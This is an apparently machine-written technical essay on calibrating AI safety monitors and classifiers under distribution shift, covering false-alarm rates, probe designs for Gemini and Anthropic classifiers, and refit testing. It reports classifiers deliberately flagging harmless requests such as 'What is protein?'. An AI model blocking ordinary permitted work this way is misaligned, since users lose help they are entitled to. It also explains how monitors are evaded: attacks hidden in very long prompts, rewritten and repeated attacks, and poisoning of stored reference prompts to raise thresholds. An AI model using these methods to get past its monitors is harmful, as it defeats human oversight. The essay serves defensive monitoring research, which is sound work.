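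Suppose harmless scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set at the 99th percentile, which is 2.33. If the mean in deployed traffic is 1, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above it, and about 9.2% of harmless conversations exceed it. A wider spread also raises the rate. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 6% of harmless conversations exceed the threshold. If the mean falls to −1 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the rate drops to 0.04%, but the scores of attacks have probably fallen too, and the monitor will miss more of them.

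Small percentages matter because attacks are rare. The proportion of alarms that are real is:

attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + false alarms)

The table applies this to a million harmless conversations and 100 attacks, of which the monitor catches 90.

| Mean harmless score | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the reference traffic | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9%, or 1 in 112 |
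| 1 | 92,000 | 90 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,023 |

A reviewer who spends a minute on each alarm would need about 170 hours in the first case and more than 1,500 in the second. The shift might also raise the attacks' scores, so that the monitor catches more than 90 of the 100. Even if it caught them all, only about one alarm in 900 would be real.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5%. The highest threshold the sample can justify is its highest score. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above that level, the chance that none of the 59 examples would is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The same formula gives 299 examples for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%.

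The examples used to set a threshold have to be independent and come from the same distribution as the deployed traffic. Gao tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, using monitors meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out the planted instructions. Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless cases, aiming for at most 10% false alarms, and tested them on 75 other harmless cases from different tasks. The false alarm rate was 18.7% for a monitor that read activations and 20.0% for monitors that used the text, alone or with activations. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

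Another of Gao's probes ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many alarms to be usable.

The threshold also has to match the unit the operator reviews. An agent may take many steps in one task, and one alarm is enough to interrupt it. If each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a 10-step task has a 40% chance of at least one, and a 20-step task has a 64% chance. A developer who calibrates on single steps and deploys on whole tasks will get far more interruptions than planned, even if the text is the same.

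### The reference data for Gemini's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a monitor's reference data can differ from its traffic. The paper's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems.

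The researchers used different data to train the probes, choose the thresholds and test the results.

| Type of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | Includes traffic from one Google product | Includes traffic from a second product, without coding prompts | Includes traffic from the second product, coding prompts only |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
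| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations with several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and automatic red teaming | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column. The training set has only 3,175 prompts, including 41 harmful multi-turn conversations, while the test includes about 33,000 ordinary short prompts. The thresholds come from prompts that aren't about code, but the test uses coding prompts, so even the false positive rate on ordinary traffic measures performance under a distribution shift.

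Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. Only ordinary prompts and short attacks were available when they chose the threshold, so the quantity to minimise was:

(50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) ÷ 55

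A threshold with 1% false alarms and 10% missed attacks scores 1.82%. A higher threshold with 0.2% false alarms and 16% missed attacks has a lower score, 1.64%, so the rule selects it.

The weights apply to rates, so their practical effect depends on how common attacks are. One percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. In the invented traffic above, those are 10,000 false alarms and ten missed attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, one missed attack would count as much as only 100 false alarms.

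The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the probe design they eventually selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. A probe's published miss rate therefore depends on how heavily its developers chose to weight missed attacks, as well as on the quality of the probe.

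### How a long prompt hides an attack

The simplest probe in the study scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The failure comes from averaging scores over the whole prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (1,000 − 100) ÷ 200 = +4.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is (1,000 − 899,900) ÷ 900,000, or about −1, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a threshold low enough to catch this attack would also flag nearly all harmless code.

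With an attention probe, the problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful tokens then have 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt, which scores about +9.9, but less than 2% in the 900,000-token prompt, which scores about −0.8. The real attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones.

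Adding long prompts to the training data reduced those figures to 9.4% and 1.3%, so the design can handle long prompts when trained on them. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the training machines' memory. The false alarm rate on long harmless prompts also rose from 0.0% to 1.2%.

### Taking the maximum

A solution that takes less compute is to change how the probe combines its token scores. If it takes the highest score instead of the average, the harmful request above scores +10 whether the prompt has 200 tokens or 900,000. Kramár and colleagues call the basic version MultiMax. It has several sets of weights, takes the highest token score for each and adds the results. Another version computes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence.

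Using the maximum score creates the opposite problem, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to contain something that looks suspicious. If each position has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 200-token prompt triggers an alarm 0.02% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. A threshold set using short prompts is therefore a poor guide to the highest score to expect in a long one.

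The table shows both problems. The prompted language model in the last row reads the text and decides whether it is an attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
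| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

An ordinary attention probe switched to the maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. One of the MultiMax probes flagged 82% of them. The windowed probe avoided both extremes without any long prompts in its training data, and the researchers selected it for further experiments. A probe designed by an automated search program was about as good, missing 4.8% of long attacks and flagging 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

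These results are strong evidence that a probe's design can compensate for a case missing from its training data. They are weaker evidence about real long sessions, since a short request next to a code repository is a simple kind of long prompt. In an agent's session, signs of harm might be spread over many messages, none of which stands out enough to raise the maximum score.

Conversations with several turns are closer to that situation. In the test, they began with harmless or ambiguous messages and became malicious only later. The windowed probe missed 26.3% of them, three times its miss rate for short attacks. The monitors that missed the fewest also flagged most of the harmless conversations about security. This may be partly because the training data contained few such harmless conversations.

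### Jailbreaks and adversaries

Kramár and colleagues also applied known jailbreaks to the harmful prompts in their short test set. The averaging linear probe missed 70.5% of the jailbroken prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% and the windowed probe missed 2.4%. Although the windowed probe had never trained on jailbreaks, it did better on them than on the plain requests, perhaps because well-known jailbreaks contain conspicuous text of their own.

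It did much worse on new attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the test, missing 42.5% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The researchers had another model check that the replies were harmful, to exclude attacks that had become harmless in the rewriting. They call this test adaptive red teaming, but in the final version the attacking model made only one attempt and received no feedback. In earlier trials, letting it learn from its failures had worked no better than repeating independent first attempts.

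Moving the alarm threshold works better for ordinary drift than for attacks. When a company adds a coding product, the new prompts may score higher than the old ones, but users don't choose them for their scores. The operator can sample the new traffic, measure the change and move the threshold. An attacker, however, looks for prompts that the monitor scores as harmless. Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, and a threshold low enough to catch these prompts would also flag the many genuine requests with similar scores.

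Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 42.5% chance of escaping the monitor, the chance that at least one of five gets through is about 94%. Failed attempts give the operator some evidence, since several alarms from one account are more suspicious than one. Calibration on harmless traffic can limit false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the share of attacks that a monitor will miss. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

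### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Using two thresholds can reduce both kinds of error. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model decides on the prompts in between. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash read fewer than 10% of the prompts.

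The size of the gain is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the researchers compared thresholds using the test data, which may slightly favour the combination. The combination also helps only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. A long attack that an averaging probe scores at −1, like ordinary code, would fall below the lower threshold and never reach the language model. The lower threshold therefore needs checking against unfamiliar attacks, just as the upper one needs checking against unfamiliar harmless traffic.

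### Anthropic's classifiers on production traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several versions to refuse 0.1% of the user chats in WildChat. On production traffic, three of these versions refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%.

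In a million conversations, the operator would have expected 1,000 refusals and seen between 360 and 730. The shift to production traffic therefore reduced the number of alarms, unlike the shift in Gao's experiment. This may be because WildChat contains more conversations that resemble the forbidden subjects than Anthropic's traffic does. The third figure is less comparable, because that system refuses a conversation only if both of its stages flag it, and the 0.1% target applied only to the second stage.

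The final version uses a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language-model classifier also examines the conversation, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic explains that more false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of a refusal.

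Cunningham and colleagues tested this version from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation of the classifiers.

The 0.05% is a refusal rate, not a false positive rate, because it includes any attacks that the system correctly refused. False alarms therefore make up at most 0.05% of conversations. The figure does not measure missed attacks. The evidence on those comes from paid testers, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The system's published error rates therefore use two reference distributions, with refusals measured on ordinary customers and misses on paid testers.

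The thresholds for the two stages can also be set using different datasets. In an earlier version with two language-model classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from past testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold using WildChat. The suitability of these thresholds therefore depended on how well the old attacks represented new ones and how well WildChat represented harmless traffic, respectively.

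### Deliberately flagging harmless requests

Later reports from Anthropic show that a high false alarm rate can be a choice. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it worried that the model could help users carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to react to some requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier release, and it made a successful jailbreak less likely to reach dangerous material because a small evasion would expose only requests within the margin.

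Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example of the effect on users. The question "What is protein?" caused the service to switch to a less capable model, though it later received a normal answer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted another set of classifiers, which covers requests about developing advanced language models, to new threats.

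After researchers at Amazon found a way around a cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic retrained it with that kind of attack added to the training data. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

Retraining can also reduce false alarms. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained it. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have reduced alarms, but it would have let through more of the lower-scoring harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but it gives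 no miss rate, so the 85% measures the benefit to users and not whether safety declined.

### An old threshold on a new model

A threshold can become outdated even if the traffic stays the same, because a new version of the model produces different activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold for 1% false alarms and applied the same probes and thresholds to a later version of the model. In 18 such comparisons using public models, false alarms at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven.

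The false alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two releases of the chat version, false alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator monitoring only AUROC would have missed both problems, and one monitoring only the number of alarms might have mistaken the second for an improvement.

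The simple model of a shifting mean and spread describes these changes well. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores of harmless prompts to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. This accounted for the change in the false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had clearly changed.

The repair is also simple. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and took a new 99th percentile, which brought the false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons in their first group. This needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score very high, they fill the top 1% and raise the threshold to their level. In the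 experiment, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Rounding errors

The same model and prompt can give slightly different activations on different runs. Computers round intermediate sums, so the result can depend on the order in which they add numbers, and that order can change with the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The number format also affects the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three batch sizes and three number formats.

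When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts differed between two runs, compared with 2.8% at the 20th generated token. Most of this increase came from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model writes, and everything after that word may then differ. At the 20th token, about 0.15% of verdicts differed where the two runs had produced the same tokens, and 12.9% differed where the text had diverged. In the most precise format, changing only the batch size changed none of the verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

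Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy because they largely cancel. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points. Rounding is therefore a much smaller problem for calibration than a change of traffic or model, though it can matter to someone who needs to reproduce a particular alarm.

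Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, which are easier to classify than attacks. Khatri expects safety probes at low false positive rates to be more sensitive. The changes might also cancel out less for these probes, because more harmless conversations score just below a threshold far out in the tail than just above it. Random noise would then create slightly more false alarms than it removes.

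## Testing whether a result depends on the reference data

Khatri's rounding experiment measured how often a probe's verdict changed when nothing important had changed. Researchers can use a similar comparison to test whether a result depends on the reference data, by refitting the tool on different data and checking whether the conclusion stays the same. This works for lenses, steering vectors and alarm thresholds.

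### The refit test

The test has five steps.

1. Write down the conclusion, such as "about 2% of chats need review".
2. Fix the model, the inputs and every setting except the reference data.
3. Refit the tool several times on fresh samples of the original corpus, to measure noise.
4. Refit it several times on samples of another corpus, of the same size.
5. Check whether the conclusion changes between corpora by more than it changes within one.

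For tools that aren't fitted, the researcher changes the stored reference directly, for example by trying several baseline inputs or replacement values. If fitting uses a random seed, each refit also needs a new seed, because changing the seed alone can change many of a sparse autoencoder's latents.

Refitting once on each of two corpora can't show whether a difference in results comes from the corpus or from noise. With three refits per corpus, the six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the corpus made no difference, the chance that one particular corpus would give the three lowest results is 1 in 20. With five refits per corpus, the chance that it would give the five lowest is 1 in 252.

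Repeating the refits at several sample sizes shows whether the original sample was large enough. The sample size needed varies by dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors for easily steered behaviours needed fewer examples to come close to the full-data vector.

### An invented monitor, refitted six times

Suppose a monitor projects each chat's activation onto a fixed direction and standardizes the result:

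score = (projection − m) ÷ s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of 400 web passages. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 3, meaning the projection exceeds m + 3s. Its developer runs it on 10,000 stored chats and concludes that about 2% of them need review. The projections of these chats are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.

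| Fitting sample | m | s | Alarm when projection exceeds | Chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 228 |
| Web 2 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 4.86 | 314 |
| Web 3 | 2.04 | 1.03 | 5.13 | 166 |
| Chat 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 13 |
| Chat 2 | 2.97 | 0.96 | 5.85 | 22 |
| Chat 3 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 6.07 | 11 |

The second web sample produces nearly twice as many alarms as the third from sampling noise alone. Changing the corpus has a much larger effect, since the lowest web result is more than seven times the highest chat result. The conclusion that 2% of chats need review therefore depends on the corpus.

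Which of two products has the higher average score on the same monitor does not depend on the reference data. If chats from product A have an average projection of 3.2 and those from product B have 2.8, product A's average score is higher under all six fits, because refitting only shifts and rescales the scores.

A similarity score would not have revealed the problem, because the scores from any two of these fits have a correlation of exactly 1. Yet switching from the first web sample to the first chat sample removes 94% of the alarms. Fits can also produce different outputs without changing the conclusion. The English and Chinese lenses that He and colleagues fitted usually ranked different tokens first, but "London" and 伦敦 both indicate that the model is representing the same city.

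### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were identifying an indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date with a later year. To measure sampling noise, they used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They then searched for a circuit on each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs:

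Jaccard index = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generator. The paraphrasing test left out verb agreement, so the last column averages only the five combinations of model and task with reported results for all three tests.

| Change to the data | Average index, all combinations tested | Average index, same five combinations |
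|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism persists when the prompts change, although individual connections vary with the sample.

The comparison is weak evidence for this. In theory, bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size, so the large gap between them suggests that something else differed, such as the number of prompts. The quality of the circuits also differed. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% with new datasets. So it is unclear how much noise to expect in the paraphrasing test.

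The instability arises because a connection's measured effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would leave an error of about 5% for the exact effects and more than 10% for the approximation. The search then keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so a small error can add or remove any connection near the cutoff.

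Two circuits can also perform about equally well and have little in common. On the date task, two search settings for the chat version of Llama produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections. Their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, but their overlap index was 0.086, which implies that they shared three connections. A researcher could safely conclude that a small circuit reproduces about 80% of the model's answers, but not that a particular connection is essential.

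Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in their bootstrap results, only verb agreement in GPT-2 met this threshold, and it produced the same circuit every time.

### A stable lens for images

*JLD* describes a much more stable tool, a Jacobian lens for an image model that measures how different two pictures look to people. The lens keeps the 64 directions, out of 384, in which a small change to an early activation most affects the model's output, averaged over 100 photographs. An overlap of 1 between two lenses means their directions span the same space, and random sets of directions overlap by about 0.167.

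The results depended far more on which effect the developers measured than on which photographs they used. Lenses fitted on separate halves of the photographs overlapped the full lens by 0.935–0.963, and their average correlation with human ratings was within 0.0004 of the full lens's. A lens fitted on only 10 photographs still overlapped it by 0.877. But when the developers measured the effect on the next layer instead of the final output, the overlap fell to 0.510 and the average correlation fell from 0.913 to about 0.88.

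The figures for the halves probably overstate how well two independent lenses would agree, because the full lens used the photographs from both halves. The paper also reports a small test on a second image collection, in which lenses fitted to single images had a median overlap of 0.710 with the full lens. This is close to the 0.69 between two fits to the same image, so changing the collection added no visible disagreement beyond noise. But both collections consist of ordinary pictures, and single-image lenses are noisy enough that the test could miss a modest difference.

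Stability across samples of one corpus doesn't show that a result will hold on another, because those samples tend to share the same gaps and misleading associations. The three web samples for the invented monitor gave means within 0.09 of one another, yet the chat mean was a full point higher. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted probes for chemical properties on 100 bootstrap samples and found nearly identical directions for almost every property, but warns that this does not rule out confounding.

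### Re-estimating on deployed traffic

If a result depends on the corpus, the operator can re-estimate the reference statistics on deployed traffic without labelling it. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) analyses when this helps. In the paper's model, two classes are equally common, their scores have means μ and −μ and the same standard deviation σ, and the threshold is 0. In deployment, every score shifts by the same unknown amount. The operator can keep the threshold at 0 or move it to the average of n new scores.

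A sample average is noisy, so moving the threshold helps only if the shift is larger than about:

critical shift ≈ √(μ² + σ²) ÷ √n

This is one standard error of the average. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, it is 0.22 for 100 chats and 0.02 for 10,000, so noise is a minor problem for a busy service.

A change in the mix of traffic is a bigger problem, and more data doesn't solve it. Suppose the class at μ is harmful and the average score rises from 0 to 1. The rise has two possible causes, which require opposite responses.

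| Cause of the higher average | Errors with the old threshold | Errors after moving it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rose by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| The harmful share rose from 50% to 75% | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second case, moving the threshold makes the monitor more lenient just as attacks become more common. The average alone can't show the cause, but the full set of scores might, because the scores cluster around −1 and 3 in the first case and around −2 and 2 in the second.

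Attacks are usually too rare to move an average this far, but they can easily distort a high percentile. Suppose an operator resets the threshold every week so that 1% of all traffic raises an alarm. If 20,000 of a million chats are harmful and have the highest scores, including them in the reference data raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 10,000 of them. The monitor misses the other half, and the number of alarms still looks normal.

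Mixing corpora is less drastic than replacing one, but it can also hide unusual inputs. If the invented monitor is fitted to half web text and half chat, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, because the gap between the two kinds of text adds to the spread. The monitor then flags 22 of the 10,000 chats, close to the result of the chat-only fits. But it flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary web passages, compared with 13 before, so it would also miss more unusual ones. Using separate statistics for each kind of text avoids this if the operator can tell the two kinds apart.

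### Adapting a dictionary without retraining it

A sparse autoencoder stores thousands of directions, so re-estimating a mean is not enough. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapt the dictionary using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text (*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*). They leave the encoder unchanged, so each input activates the same latents with the same values as before. They change only the decoder's directions, in two steps.

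The method first finds the directions that account for most of the squared length of the new activations, then rotates the dictionary so that its main directions span the same space. For example, a dictionary whose only main direction is (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 9 on the activation (4, 3). Rotating that direction to (0.8, 0.6) reduces the error to zero.

The second step adjusts the decoder matrix W and offset b to minimise:

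average of ‖h − Wz − b‖² + λ₁ × (squared size of the part of W outside the new space) + λ₂ × (squared change from the rotated dictionary)

Here z contains the latents' values. This is a regression with an exact solution, so neither step needs gradient-based training.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B with recent web pages, financial filings and prompts that tend to make models invent facts. They adapted sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a related tool that rebuilds an MLP's output from its input. The table gives results for a GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts that tend to make models invent facts. The effect score is the fall in the predicted word's score after removing the 32 most important latents, divided by the difference in that word's score between using all the latents and using none.

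| Version | Effect score (higher is better) | Change in prediction loss (lower is better) | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.737 | 0.0473 | None |
| Retrained on the new text | 0.528 | 0.2763 | About 39 minutes |
| Second dictionary added to correct errors | 0.921 | 0.0212 | About 39 minutes |
| Adapted in two steps | 0.963 | 0.0014 | 0.5 seconds |

The adapted version also did best in most of the other tests. The gain was small on Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect score rose from 0.789 to 0.794 and the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060. The published times exclude the search for suitable settings. The researchers repeated this search for each kind of text and guided it partly by the same measures they report.

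The GPT-2 test also shows that similarity scores can mislead. Rotation alone made the dictionary's main space match the new activations perfectly, but the effect score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The rotated directions needed the second step to work with the latents' old values.

The theory also fits transcoders better than sparse autoencoders. It explains the failures by assuming that a dictionary matches its original text and then loses that match on new text. Based on the published distances, the overlap between the dictionary's main space and that of its original text was about 0.73 for the GPT-2 transcoder but only 0.26 for the sparse autoencoder. Much of the autoencoder's mismatch therefore existed before the text changed.

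A latent's label can also become outdated, because its direction changes while its activity stays the same. Lim and colleagues checked nine latents for nationalities, first names and professions. Each latent still pushed the model's output the same way in 93–96% of cases. The method can't supply a latent that the encoder lacks. These experiments did not include chats or jailbreaks.

### The costs of a new reference

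These repairs require activations from real conversations, which users may not have agreed to share and outside researchers can rarely obtain. A system can update itself as traffic arrives without keeping the original data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this approach suits private deployments but increases the risk of drift.

Labelled harmful examples would help an operator check that an update hasn't weakened the monitor, but they are scarce. If the updated monitor catches 18 of 20 known attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 68% to 99%. McKenzie and colleagues found that a few dozen labelled examples from the new domain can still improve a probe's ranking.

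Refitting also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. A chat with a projection of 5.5 scores 3.5 on the invented monitor under the first web fit and 2.5 under the first chat fit. A chart of monthly alarms would show a sudden drop even though the model had not changed. The operator can avoid this problem by keeping the old version of the monitor and running both versions on the same stored chats.

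### What to report

Interpretability research has no widely enforced standard for such details. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that researchers would revise continuously. For activation patching, their suggestions include using several prompt distributions and tracking how the results vary. As a precedent, they cite MIAME, a biology standard for the minimum information researchers should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

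Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers making causal claims should state their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Refitting on another corpus could serve as such a test. In their audit of 30 interpretability papers, neither of two reviewers found a section devoted to these assumptions, but the reviewers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed discussions in the main text. A separate audit of the main text of ten papers found partial discussions in six.

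Researchers can complete existing checklists without reporting their reference data. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes a completed checklist with questions about data splits, settings and error bars. The answer to the question about training and test details is "not applicable" because the study trained no model. A researcher using a ready-made lens could give the same answer and never name the corpus used to fit the lens.

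*JLD* takes a more practical approach, advising developers to store the lens with its random seed, model version, settings, fitted statistics and a list of the fitting data. A short report for the invented monitor could contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | English passages from a named and dated web collection |
| Chat template | None for the web passages, the model's default for chats |
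| Token positions | Last token of each passage or prompt |
| Sample size | 400 passages per fit |
| Threshold | Score above 3, equal to a projection above 5.00 |
| Refit variation | 166–314 alarms per 10,000 chats with three web samples, 11–22 with three chat samples |

For an ablation experiment, the entries would include the replacement value instead of the threshold. Publishing a monitor's exact threshold could help attackers, but an operator can give the threshold to an outside auditor and publish the other entries.
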